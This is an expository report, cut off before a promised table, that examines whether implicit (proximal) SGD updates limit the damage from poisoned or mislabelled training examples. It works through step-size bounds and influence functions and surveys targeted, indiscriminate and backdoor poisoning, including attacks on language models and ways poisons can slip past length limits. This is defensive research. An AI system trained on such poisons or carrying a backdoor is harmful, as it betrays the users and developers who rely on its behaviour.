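# Implicit (proximal) SGD updates as a defence against poisoned training examples

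## Poisoned examples and the size of a training step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models. It adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in many small steps, each computed from one training example or a small group. In a data poisoning attack, somebody plants crafted examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Implicit SGD, also called proximal SGD, is a variant that uses the gradient at the parameters where a step ends instead of where it starts. Statisticians adopted it because its steps are shorter and steadier than those of ordinary SGD. Shorter steps also suggest a defence against poisoning, since an example that cannot move the model far would seem unable to do it much harm.

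### One step on one example

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. The ordinary SGD step, or explicit update, moves the parameters the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient at the old parameters)

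Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that the trainer picks. The length of the step is η times the length of the gradient, so an example with a large enough gradient can cause an enormous step.

To illustrate, suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts w·x for an input x. If the right answer is y and the loss is ½(wx − y)², the gradient is (wx − y)x. Training starts at w = 1 with a learning rate of η = 0.1. An ordinary example with x = 1 and y = 3 has a gradient of −2, so w moves to 1.2, slightly closer to the exact fit at w = 3. If a clerk had typed 300 instead of 3, the gradient would be −299 and w would jump from 1 to 30.9. A correctly labelled example with a large input can also cause a large step. With x = 10 and y = 30, w = 3 is still an exact fit, but the gradient at w = 1 is −200 and the step moves w to 21, far past 3.

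That overshoot comes from curvature, the second derivative of the loss, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the invented model the curvature is x², so it is 1 for the ordinary example and 100 for the large input. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a loss of constant curvature S. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS, so if S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. The large input's curvature of 100 gives a factor of −9, which took w from 2 below the answer to 18 above it.

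With many parameters the curvature becomes a matrix, the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue takes the place of S. In a neural network, though, a step that is too long does not always ruin training. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the whole dataset at once, the largest curvature rose past 2/η, the parameters began to oscillate and the loss went up for a while. The curvature then fell on its own, and training continued.

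The mistyped label lengthened the step without changing the curvature, whereas the large input increased both. This difference matters because how much an implicit update shrinks the step depends on the curvature.

### Batches, epochs and large models

In practice, trainers average the gradients over a mini-batch, a subset of the data, and take one step per batch. A full pass through the dataset is an epoch, and training often runs for several (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). In a mini-batch of 100, the mistyped label would move w by about 0.3 instead of 29.9. But averaging shrinks every example's contribution by the same factor, so the mistyped example still moves w about 150 times as far as its correct version would.

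The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, has 375 billion parameters. Each of its 450,000 pre-training steps used 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), or about 33.5 million tokens. The learning rate peaked at 0.00014. If all sequences in a batch count equally, one poisoned sequence has a weight of about 0.02% in the average gradient. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so step length is no longer proportional to gradient length.

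The developers capped the length of the whole batch's gradient at 1.0, and the cap took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. This common precaution is easy to confuse with per-example clipping, which shortens each example's gradient before averaging. If one bad example dominates a batch, a cap on the whole batch shortens the step but doesn't change its direction.

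### Accidental corruption

Most bad training examples are accidental. In labelled images, the usual fault is a wrong label. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) puts the rate at 8.09% across 30,908 ImageNet records with corrected labels. In large numbers, such errors can do serious damage. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, raised test accuracy by up to 47 points when they retrained without the examples their audit had flagged.

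They also found that gradient length is a middling guide to which labels are wrong. Once a network had fitted nearly all of its wrong labels, gradient length separated wrong from right with a score of at most 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure of where in the network each gradient acts scored 0.94 to 0.96. This is a reason for caution about any defence that uses length alone, although the result concerns a model late in training, after the wrong labels have already affected it.

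Training text can also be corrupted by accident. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) argues that garbled pages inevitably slip into web-scale datasets, and its experiments include training small language models with 5% random noise to measure the effect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open language model OLMo 2, describes finding binary-encoded files in the code data and long runs of repeated text in many of the batches where the loss or the gradient suddenly spiked. Removing such runs made the spikes rarer but did not eliminate them.

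However, the same repeated text didn't always cause a spike. It could set one off in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. *K2-Horizon* describes something similar. Near step 199,555 the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run kept spiking at almost the same place when the developers resumed it from a nearby checkpoint. It got past that point only after they went back about 3,500 steps. How far an example moves a model evidently depends on the model's current state as well as on the example, which makes it hard to call an example dangerous in itself.

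### Poison and what the attacker controls

Accidental errors in training data push the model in different directions and partly cancel. An attacker can choose poisoned examples that all push the same way, and can discard any that a known defence would stop.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as control over a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) adopt a version in which the attacker decides how many poisons to add and whether they arrive at the start of training or during a later update of a trained model. The attacker cannot change the parameters or the training procedure, and so can influence gradients only through examples. Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the labels either, as when a malware author submits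 files that antivirus tools then label. No rule for turning examples into steps will stop attackers who tamper with the parameters directly.

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower a model's general performance. The attacker needs some control of the training data and, to do well against a neural network, considerable knowledge too. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes existing attacks that use only the training data as weak and often unsuccessful against such networks. Indiscriminate poisoning is hard because the attacker has to spoil predictions across much of the data distribution, which takes substantial changes to the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) frames the problem as how an attacker who controls 1% of the data might cause a 10% increase in test error. A successful attack also tends to be noticeable,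 because ordinary accuracy figures drop.

Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's behaviour on chosen inputs without changing its behaviour on others. In the simplest case, the attacker wants a classifier to misclassify one particular image, and controls some training examples but not that image. In a backdoor attack, which NIST lists separately but this report counts as targeted, the chosen inputs are those that contain a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase. The attacker must then also control the input at the time of use, to add the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a poisoned language model likewise behaves normally on clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who has a fixed number of examples and requires this normal behaviour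 to hide the attack. Targeted attacks require less control over the training set than indiscriminate ones, and NIST calls them "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and altered ransomware samples submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new data, and the Gmail attackers sent millions of emails, so these cases are poor evidence about the effect of a handful of poisoned examples in one long training run.

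### The defence and its three claims

The hope that implicit updates can defend against poisoned examples comes from work in statistics. *Stochastic gradient descent methods for estimation with large data sets* (Tran, Toulis and Airoldi, 2015) describes the implicit update as a shrunken version of the explicit one, and says that the shrinkage prevents divergence caused by excess noise or outliers. *Asymptotic and finite-sample properties of estimators based on stochastic gradients* (2014) makes a similar contrast, describing explicit SGD as sensitive to both outliers and a badly chosen learning rate. Neither paper claims that implicit updates protect against an attacker, which is a different problem from outliers.

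Hong and colleagues come closest to presenting the idea as a security measure. In their experiments on small images of clothing, poisoned examples produced longer gradients than clean ones, and these gradients pointed in different directions. The gap in length was wider when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data. When the poison was a small patch in the corner of an image, the gap was wide at first and shrank as the model learned the patch. They conclude that a general defence must both bound the length of gradients and reduce the differences in direction. Implicit updates address length, but for the linear-type models that Tran and colleagues treat, the implicit step has exactly the same direction as the explicit one, so it does not reduce the differences in direction.

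Limiting the length of each update can still help against poisoning. Suppose no example can move the parameters by more than a distance b in one update. Then k poisons, each used once per epoch for E epochs, can push the parameters by at most k × E × b. If every set of parameters that would serve the attacker is further than that from the clean model, the attack fails, whatever the poisons contain. The defender does not have to find the poisons or guess the attacker's aim, which is an advantage over filtering. This bound is arithmetic, not a published result, and it counts only the direct pushes. Once a poison has shifted the parameters, later clean examples also produce slightly different gradients, which may cancel or enlarge the shift.

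How far a training step moves the model does seem to matter. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measure the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model assign a given test image to the attacker's chosen class. They report that the size of this step helps to predict which wrong class an attacker can most easily induce.

For the defence to work, three claims have to hold:

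1. Each step is limited. Shrinkage is a ratio and a limit is a length, so a step can shrink to a tenth of its explicit size and still be far too long. The limit has to cover the worst example an attacker could write, because that is the one to expect.
2. The limit survives approximation. Tran and colleagues find the exact implicit step for their models by solving for a single number. Neural networks offer no such shortcut, so practical versions approximate. They also have to cope with mini-batches, where a limit on the step for the whole batch need not limit any one example's share of it.
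3. Limited steps add up to a limited effect on the trained model. A hundred poisons over 40 epochs get 4,000 chances to push, and many short pushes in a constant direction cover as much ground as one long one. Nor is distance the same as behaviour: a small shift in the parameters may be enough to change the output on a single input.

### What would count as success

The natural measure of damage from indiscriminate poisoning is the relative accuracy drop, which Hong and colleagues define as the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the clean model's accuracy. A fall from 90% to 81% is a relative drop of 0.1. The defence succeeds if it makes the drop clearly smaller for the same amount of poison, without losing as much accuracy on clean data as it saves. A rule that shrinks steps can also reduce clean accuracy, because it will hold back unusual but correct examples along with the poison. In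 the invented model above, the example with x = 10 and y = 30 was correct but caused a huge step.

Overall accuracy does not reveal targeted poisoning, because the attacker tries to preserve it. Hong and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model misclassifies the target at any epoch of retraining while the relative accuracy drop stays below 0.05. Xu and colleagues require the model to output the attacker's chosen class. For a backdoor attack, the measure is how often the trigger works, along with a check that behaviour is unchanged when the trigger is absent.

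Average attack success rates can mislead because some targets are much easier to poison than others. Xu and colleagues ran a standard attack on 100 aeroplane images, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, with poison making up 1% of the training set. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 58.67% of the combinations of image and class, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them. A defence could lower the average by protecting only the images that were already hard to poison, so it needs to be shown to work on the easy ones.

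There is good evidence that implicit updates are stable over a wide range of learning rates (step-size stability), but this doesn't show that they stop poisoning, since a model can learn a backdoor while its loss falls smoothly. A defence that forces the attacker to plant many more poisoned examples would be a useful partial success, provided the attacker in the test knew about the implicit update and crafted the examples accordingly.

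## How the implicit update shrinks a step

An explicit update depends on an example's loss only through its slope at the current parameters. An implicit update takes the whole loss function into account, along with the distance that the parameters would have to travel. Write θ₀ for the parameters before the step, θ₁ for the parameters after it, ℓ(θ) for the example's loss, and γ for the learning rate (η in the formula above, but γ in most work on implicit updates). Then

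θ₁ = the θ that minimises ℓ(θ) + ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2γ)

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The first term falls as the model fits the example better. The second rises as the parameters move away from where they were, and it rises faster if γ is small. At the minimum the gradient of the sum is zero, so ∇ℓ(θ₁) + (θ₁ − θ₀)/γ = 0, which rearranges to

θ₁ = θ₀ − γ∇ℓ(θ₁)

This formula differs from the explicit one only in taking the gradient ∇ℓ at the end of the step. It is called "implicit" because θ₁ appears on both sides, so the trainer has to solve for it. If the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downward in any direction, exactly one point solves the equation, and that point is the minimum. For other losses, the equation can have several solutions, some of which are not minima.

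Ryu and Boyd show in *Stochastic Proximal Iteration* that the explicit update solves the same minimisation, but with ℓ replaced by its linear approximation at θ₀. This approximation keeps falling forever, so the explicit update doesn't account for the real loss levelling off and rising again.

Toulis, Tran and Airoldi (2015), in *Towards stability and optimality in stochastic gradient descent*, give a different intuition. The procedure begins with an explicit step. It then repeats the step from the same starting point, each time using the gradient at the last endpoint, until the endpoint stops changing. For the ordinary example in the one-parameter model above (x = 1, y = 3, starting at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1), the endpoints are 1.2, 1.18 and 1.182, and they settle at about 1.1818. This procedure is unreliable in general, though. For the large input (x = 10, y = 30), the implicit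 equation has a solution at 2.82, but the endpoints are 21, then −179, and their distance from the solution grows tenfold each round. Toulis and colleagues assume that the repetition converges.

### The linear-regression case

Linear regression has an exact formula. The model predicts x·θ, the weighted sum of the inputs in x, and the loss is half the squared residual, where the residual r = y − x·θ₀ is the gap between the label and the prediction. The explicit step is γrx. In the implicit step the residual after the update, r₁, takes the place of r. Moving the parameters by γr₁x changes the prediction by γr₁‖x‖², so r₁ = r − γr₁‖x‖². Solving for r₁ gives

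residual after the step = r / (1 + γ‖x‖²)

implicit step = γrx / (1 + γ‖x‖²)

Suppose γ = 0.1, the input has length 10 and the residual is 5. The explicit step has length 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5. It changes the prediction by 50, but a change of 5 would fit the label exactly, so the prediction overshoots by 45. The implicit update divides that length by 1 + 0.1 × 10² = 11, which gives a step of length 0.45. This changes the prediction by 4.55 and removes 91% of the error.

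The implicit step is eleven times shorter than the explicit one, yet the model learns the example far better. The shortest move that fits this label exactly has length 0.5. The implicit step covers most of that distance and never goes past it, whatever the learning rate. As a defence, shrinkage therefore prevents overshoot but doesn't stop the model from learning the example. A second visit to the same example would cut the remaining error from 0.45 to 0.04.

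On a poisoned example, the explicit step moves the parameters a long way and probably damages predictions on many other inputs, which is what an indiscriminate attacker wants. It also leaves the prediction on the poisoned example far from the attacker's label. The implicit step damages other predictions much less, but it brings the prediction on the poisoned example close to that label. For a targeted attacker, that could even be a better result, at least over a single step.

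In the one-parameter model, an implicit update on the large input moves w to 2.82 instead of 21, just short of the exact fit. On the mistyped label, it moves w to 28.2 instead of 30.9, which is hardly an improvement. The denominator contains the input and the learning rate but not the residual, so a badly wrong label gets the same proportional shrinkage as a correct one. These single-step results don't show whether implicit updates can limit an outlier's influence on the final estimate.

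### From adaptive filters to implicit SGD

Signal-processing engineers used the linear version first. Nagumo and Noda (1967), in *A learning method for system identification*, proposed "learning identification", now known as the normalised least-mean-squares filter. It works out how an unknown system behaves, including when the system's input is random and changes character over time. The ordinary least-mean-squares filter is explicit SGD for linear regression, and the normalised one divides each update by the squared length of the input. Kalluri and Arce (1999), in *A General Class of Nonlinear Normalized Adaptive Filtering Algorithms*, explain that this division keeps the update bounded when the input becomes large. It also makes the range of safe step sizes independent of the signal's statistics, which engineers often don't know in advance.

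The implicit update is close to the normalised update but not identical. A full normalised step, rx/‖x‖², fits the label exactly. The implicit step equals rx/(1/γ + ‖x‖²), which approaches the full normalised step as the learning rate γ grows. The extra 1/γ matters for very small inputs, where dividing by ‖x‖² alone would produce an enormous step.

Optimisation researchers also reached this update, starting from the proximal point algorithm that Rockafellar published in 1976. That algorithm repeatedly minimises an entire objective plus a squared-distance penalty. Bertsekas's incremental proximal methods (2011) apply the penalty to one term of a sum at a time, so each step needs only one example. The statisticians Panos Toulis and Edoardo Airoldi then studied the update for estimating parameters from large datasets, in *Asymptotic and finite-sample properties of estimators based on stochastic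 gradients*. They called it implicit SGD, after the distinction between explicit and implicit methods for differential equations, which they trace to Euler, around 1770.

Toulis, Horel and Airoldi (2015), in *Stable Robbins-Monro approximations through stochastic proximal updates*, warn against confusing implicit updates with the similarly named stochastic proximal gradient method. That method takes an ordinary explicit step on the example and then a proximal step on a separate penalty term, such as one that favours small parameters. It therefore lacks the shrinkage described here, so a trainer who wants protection from individual examples should check which "proximal" method a software library provides.

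### Curvature and the shrinkage factor

For other losses the implicit step has no such tidy formula, but an approximation shows what controls it. Over a short step, the gradient at the end is roughly the gradient at the start plus the Hessian H times the step:

∇ℓ(θ₁) ≈ ∇ℓ(θ₀) + H(θ₁ − θ₀)

Putting this into the implicit equation and collecting the terms in θ₁ − θ₀ gives (I + γH)(θ₁ − θ₀) ≈ −γ∇ℓ(θ₀), where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side is the explicit step, so

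implicit step ≈ (I + γH)⁻¹ × explicit step

Toulis and Airoldi state this result with the example's observed Fisher information in place of H. The two are equal when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. The approximation is exact if the curvature is constant, as in linear regression.

If an example's loss is quadratic with curvature h in a given direction, the implicit step in that direction is the explicit SGD step multiplied by 1/(1 + γh), where γ is the learning rate.

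| Learning rate × curvature | Explicit step, as a share of the distance to the example's minimum | Implicit step, as a share of the same distance | Shrinkage factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,000% | 91% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10,000% | 99% | 0.01 |

The implicit update shrinks a step most where the explicit step would have been far too large. When the learning rate times the curvature is below 2, the stability threshold for explicit steps, the shrinkage factor is above 1/(1 + 2), or one third, so the implicit update shortens the step by less than a factor of three. The same holds with many parameters if every eigenvalue of H lies between zero and 2/γ. This bound comes from arithmetic, not a published theorem, but it weakens the case for the defence where explicit steps already work.

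The implicit update can heavily shrink the step on an example with extreme curvature, even in a run that shows no sign of instability. The stability of training depends mostly on the average curvature over many examples, while the shrinkage depends on the curvature of one. If 99 examples have curvature 1 and one has curvature 100, the average is 1.99, so an explicit step on the averaged loss is comfortably stable at γ = 0.1. An implicit step on the high-curvature example alone would be one eleventh as long as an explicit step on it. However, an attacker does not have to write examples with such high curvature.

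With many parameters, the step can also change direction, because it shrinks more along sharply curved directions than along flat ones. If the loss curves downward, the implicit step is longer than the explicit one. With γ = 0.1 and a curvature of −5, for example, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.5), so the step doubles in length. This can't happen with convex losses, but the losses of neural networks need not be convex.

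### How far one example can move the parameters

The definition of the implicit update also gives a step bound, a limit on the length of the step. The point θ₁ minimises the loss plus the distance penalty, so its total cannot exceed the total for staying at θ₀, where the penalty is zero:

ℓ(θ₁) + ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² / (2γ) ≤ ℓ(θ₀)

Rearranged, this says that the squared length of the step is at most 2γ times the decrease in the example's loss:

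‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² ≤ 2γ × [ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ(θ₁)]

The loss need not be convex, but the total at θ₁ must be no higher than at θ₀. An exact global minimiser of the total always meets this condition. If the loss is not convex, a point that only solves θ₁ = θ₀ − γ∇ℓ(θ₁) may not meet it.

For convex losses the bound improves by a factor of two. A convex function always lies on or above its tangents, so the loss at θ₀ is at least as high as the tangent drawn at θ₁:

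ℓ(θ₀) ≥ ℓ(θ₁) + ∇ℓ(θ₁)·(θ₀ − θ₁)

The implicit equation makes ∇ℓ(θ₁) equal to (θ₀ − θ₁)/γ, so the last term is ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²/γ, and therefore

‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² ≤ γ × [ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ(θ₁)]

Both bounds follow from the definition in a few steps and are not taken from the poisoning literature. In the regression example, the loss falls from 12.5 to 0.10, so the general bound limits the step to 1.57 and the convex bound limits it to 1.11. The actual implicit step was 0.45, so both bounds are loose here, but they are still well below the explicit step of 5.

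If the loss cannot go below zero, it can decrease by at most its starting value, ℓ(θ₀). The step therefore cannot be longer than √(2γℓ(θ₀)), or √(γℓ(θ₀)) for a convex loss. The trainer can calculate this limit before taking the step. But the limit depends on the example, so an attacker who can make the starting loss arbitrarily large can also make the limit arbitrarily large. Because of the square root, though, the attacker has to quadruple the loss to double the limit.

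Ryu and Boyd prove a different comparison: for a convex loss, the implicit step is never longer than the explicit one. In a convex function the gradient cannot turn against the direction of travel, so (∇ℓ(θ₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₀))·(θ₁ − θ₀) is never negative. Substituting the implicit equation gives

‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² ≤ −γ∇ℓ(θ₀)·(θ₁ − θ₀) ≤ γ‖∇ℓ(θ₀)‖ × ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖

and dividing by the length of the step leaves γ‖∇ℓ(θ₀)‖, the length of the explicit step. A loss with no curvature gives equality, because its gradient is the same everywhere. For such an example the implicit update does nothing at all.

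### What Toulis and Airoldi prove

The theorems about implicit SGD describe how quickly the estimate approaches the true parameters over a whole run on unpoisoned data. They assume that examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. In a short sketch of why the method is stable, Toulis and colleagues argue that if an example's loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction, an implicit step divides the squared distance to the optimum by at least 1 + γμ. An explicit step has no such guarantee.

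The sketch does not distinguish the overall optimum from the optimum for a single example. Ryu and Boyd point out that with random examples the overall optimum is no longer a fixed point of each step, so an update can move parameters away from it. An implicit step reliably approaches the minimum of the current example's loss, which for a poisoned example means the parameters that suit the attacker.

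The full analysis treats the disagreement between examples as noise. *Asymptotic and finite-sample properties of estimators based on stochastic gradients* considers models whose likelihood depends on the parameters through x·θ, trained with a learning rate that decays over time. The bound on the expected squared error has two parts. One shrinks at the same rate as the learning rate, as in explicit SGD. The other comes from the starting error and decays to zero whatever the initial learning rate, whereas the known bounds for explicit SGD contain a term that can amplify the starting error exponentially.

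A simplified calculation in the same paper shows how bad this can get. Let the learning rate at step n be γ₁/n, and ignore noise. Each explicit step multiplies the error in a direction with curvature λ by 1 − γ₁λ/n, and each implicit step divides it by 1 + γ₁λ/n. If γ₁λ is 20, the explicit error grows to about 92,000 times its starting size after nine steps, before the falling learning rate starts to shrink it. The first implicit step divides the error by 21, and every later one reduces it further.

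A smaller γ₁ would stabilise explicit SGD but can slow its convergence. Toulis and Airoldi show that stability requires γ₁ to be below 2 divided by the largest curvature, while fast convergence requires it to be above 1 divided by twice the smallest. In one of their simulations the curvatures ran from 0.5 to 5, so γ₁ had to be both below 0.4 and above 1, which is impossible. They had to cap the learning rate to make explicit SGD usable, and it still became unstable at the larger settings. Implicit SGD ran without the cap, and its variance stayed close to the theoretical prediction throughout.

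The second main result is that implicit and explicit SGD have the same asymptotic variance. With enough data and the same learning rates, their estimates scatter equally around the truth. This is because the shrinkage factor (I + γH)⁻¹ approaches the identity matrix as γ falls towards zero, so the two steps become the same. This is good for statisticians, who get the added stability without extra variance in the long run. It is less welcome for a defence. A decaying learning rate shortens every step but also removes the difference between implicit and explicit ones, so the implicit update gives almost no extra shrinkage when a poisoned example arrives late.

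Implicit SGD remains stable with a bad learning rate, but its estimates are noisier. In their one-parameter example, with the noise variance and the average squared input both equal to 1, the limiting variance is γ₁²/(2γ₁ − 1) divided by the number of examples. This variance, multiplied by the number of examples, is 1 at the best setting, γ₁ = 1, and about 5.3 at γ₁ = 10. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Fast Compute for ML Optimization*, also note that implicit SGD needs a suitable schedule of learning rates.

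Lee, Lee and Won (2022), in *Statistical inference with implicit SGD*, found that two assumptions in Toulis and Airoldi's proofs contradict each other. One limits how steep the loss can be anywhere, and the other requires it to grow steeper without limit away from the minimum. Lee, Lee and Won also found a flaw in the proof that the estimates follow a normal distribution in the limit. Their new proofs establish the same error bound, stability and normal limit without the contradictory assumptions, and extend these results to smooth convex losses that don't depend on x·θ.

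Ryu and Boyd give a stability bound that holds under even weaker assumptions. For convex losses, the expected distance to the set of optimal parameters is at most the starting distance plus σ times the sum of the learning rates so far, where σ is the average length of an example's gradient at an optimum. This is a weak limit on the harm that bad examples can do, because σ is an average over whatever data the trainer is using, and poisons with large gradients would raise it. The optimum is also that of the poisoned data.

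### Solving for one number

An exact implicit step can take a lot of computation. Ryu and Boyd estimate that, for a general convex loss, the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of parameters, while for an explicit step it grows in proportion to that number. Many statistical models don't have this problem. In a generalised linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, the loss depends on the parameters only through the score x·θ. The gradient is therefore a multiple of x wherever it is evaluated. The implicit step is too, so only the multiple has to be found.

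Call it s, so that the step is sx and the score rises by s‖x‖². For a label y and a model that predicts h(score), Toulis and Airoldi reduce the update to

s = γ × [y − h(x·θ₀ + s‖x‖²)]

As s grows, the left side rises and the right side falls or stays level, so the two are equal at exactly one value of s. This solution lies between zero and the explicit value, γ[y − h(x·θ₀)], and a simple search, such as repeatedly halving that interval, finds it quickly. Toulis and colleagues extend the method to any loss that depends on the parameters through x·θ.

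In logistic regression, for example, the model converts the score into a probability that the label is 1. With γ = 0.1, an input of length 10, a label of 1 and a starting score of 0 (a probability of 50%), the explicit step has length 0.5 and raises the probability to 99.3%. Solving the equation for the implicit step gives a length of 0.16 and a probability of 84%. The true shrinkage factor is 0.33, fairly close to the 0.29 that the curvature approximation predicts.

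Now suppose the starting score is −10, so the model assigns label 0 a probability of almost 1, as it would for an easy example whose label has been flipped to 1. The loss is close to a straight line at that point, so the curvature approximation predicts almost no shrinkage (a factor of 0.9995). The exact implicit step shrinks somewhat more, by a factor of 0.84, because the curvature increases along the way. Its length is still 0.84, about five times that of the implicit step on the uncertain example. Shrinkage is therefore weakest here on the example whose given label the model considers least probable.

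The search adds little to the running time. Toulis and Airoldi fitted a model with 794 input variables to about 1.4 million air-pollution records in roughly two minutes on a laptop. In simulations on smaller datasets, the error was about 10% higher than with a standard non-stochastic fitting routine.

Ryu and Boyd save further time by switching to explicit SGD once the implicit and explicit steps have been nearly identical for several iterations in a row. In their experiments, the switch made almost no difference to performance. It is sensible for unpoisoned data but would be a mistake in a defence, because the first extreme example to arrive after the switch would cause a full explicit step.

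The shortcut fails when the gradient's direction changes as well as its length. The Cox model of survival times has this problem because each person's likelihood involves everyone else still at risk. Toulis and Airoldi use the old parameters to compute the part that involves other people, and solve implicitly for the rest. More generally, they suggest an explicit update for the direction and an implicit one for the scale. This keeps the search one-dimensional, but the result is no longer the exact minimiser that the step bounds require.

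## Whether implicit updates give bounded influence

Robust statistics is mostly about how far one example can move the final estimate, rather than the parameters in a single update. An estimator has bounded influence if this distance is limited even for the most extreme example. Implicit updates bound influence for some losses, but only while the learning rate stays well above zero. In linear regression, they limit the effect of extreme inputs but not of extreme labels.

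### Influence and breakdown

Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light are a standard example. Their mean is 26.2 in the dataset's units. Changing the lowest value from −44 to −1,000 lowers the mean to 11.7 but doesn't change the median, because that value was already below it.

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the usual model of contaminated data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) applies it to data poisoning. In this model, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and a share ε comes from any other distribution, which an attacker may choose.

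Frank Hampel's influence function measures how a very small amount of contamination at a point z shifts an estimate. If copies of z are added to a very large clean dataset as a share ε of the data, the influence function is the resulting shift divided by ε, as ε shrinks towards zero. For the mean, it equals z minus the mean, which grows without limit as z moves away. For the median of normally distributed data with standard deviation σ, it is about ±1.25σ, however extreme z is. The largest absolute value of the influence function is called the gross-error sensitivity. It is infinite for the mean and about 1.25σ for the median, so contaminating 1% of the data shifts the median by only about 0.0125σ.

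The breakdown point, which describes heavier contamination, is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and 50% for the median.

Bounded influence can still be large, especially with many parameters. Zhao notes that corrupted points can move the mean of d-dimensional data by a distance of order ε√d. An ordinary point from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions lies about √d from the centre, so an attacker can put every poisoned point at that distance, all in the same direction, without making any of them unusually long. With a million dimensions and 1% poison, the mean moves by about 10 standard deviations. Any limit on length loose enough to leave ordinary examples unchanged will allow this.

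### The influence of a training example

An M-estimator is the set of parameters that minimises an average loss, so the definition covers least squares, logistic regression and many other models. Let θ* be the minimiser on clean data and H the average curvature there. If an attacker adds a share ε of copies of z, the new minimiser is the point where the clean data's average gradient, weighted by 1 − ε, cancels the gradient on z, weighted by ε. Near θ*, the clean data's average gradient is roughly H times the shift in the parameters. Solving for the shift and dividing by ε gives

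influence of z = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

Since H does not depend on z, the influence is bounded exactly when the example's gradient at θ* is bounded. In linear regression the gradient is −rx, where r is the residual, so an extreme label or an extreme input can have unbounded influence. In logistic regression the gradient is −(y − p)x, where p is the predicted probability. A wrong label contributes a factor of at most 1, but the influence of a mislabelled example still grows without bound as the norm of x increases.

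### Decaying learning rates

Implicit SGD with a decaying learning rate converges to the same parameters as explicit SGD, so it has the same influence function. Toulis and Airoldi point out that when SGD samples repeatedly from a fixed dataset, those parameters are the maximum likelihood estimate for that dataset, including any poisoned examples. The influence function for both methods is therefore the one given above, which is unbounded for least squares.

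The simplest of Toulis and Airoldi's models shows this at every step of a run. When the input is always 1, the model estimates a mean. With a learning rate of 1/n at step n, the two updates become

explicit: θₙ = [(n − 1)θₙ₋₁ + yₙ] / n

implicit: θₙ = [nθₙ₋₁ + yₙ] / (n + 1)

The explicit update computes the ordinary mean of the labels. The implicit update also computes a mean, but counts the starting value as one extra observation. On Newcomb's data, starting from zero, the altered measurement would shift the explicit estimate by 14.5 and the implicit estimate by 14.3. The implicit update is linear in yₙ, so doubling an outlier's distance doubles its effect.

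Raising the learning rate makes this worse. The implicit procedure stays stable, but Toulis and Airoldi observe that it gives the latest observation more weight relative to the previous estimate. This increases the influence of whichever example comes last.

Toulis and Airoldi show that an implicit step finds the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on the previous ones, with variance γ. For squared loss, this is the update of a linear Gaussian filter, a Bayesian method that maintains a normal distribution over the parameters and revises it after each observation. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) proves that a single corrupted observation can change this distribution without limit. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) finds the same for the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear models by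 linearising them. Both works restore a limit by weighting each observation, with weights that fall fast enough as observations become more extreme. The shrinkage in an implicit linear-regression step doesn't do this, because it depends on the input and not on the label.

### Constant learning rates

The case for implicit updates is stronger if the learning rate never decays. The results in this part and the next are short derivations, not published findings.

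With a constant rate γ, the parameters never settle. They fluctuate around a point where the average update is zero. The implicit step in linear regression is γrx/(1 + γ‖x‖²), so at that point

average of rx / (1 + γ‖x‖²) = 0

This is the condition for weighted least squares, with weight 1/(1 + γ‖x‖²) on each example. If training draws examples independently, the long-run average of the parameters satisfies it exactly, because the update is linear in the parameters. If explicit SGD is stable, its parameters average to the unweighted least-squares solution instead.

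The table shows the long-run average of w for the same one-parameter model, trained on 99 ordinary examples (x = 1, y = 3) and one bad one. Without the bad example, the average would be 3.

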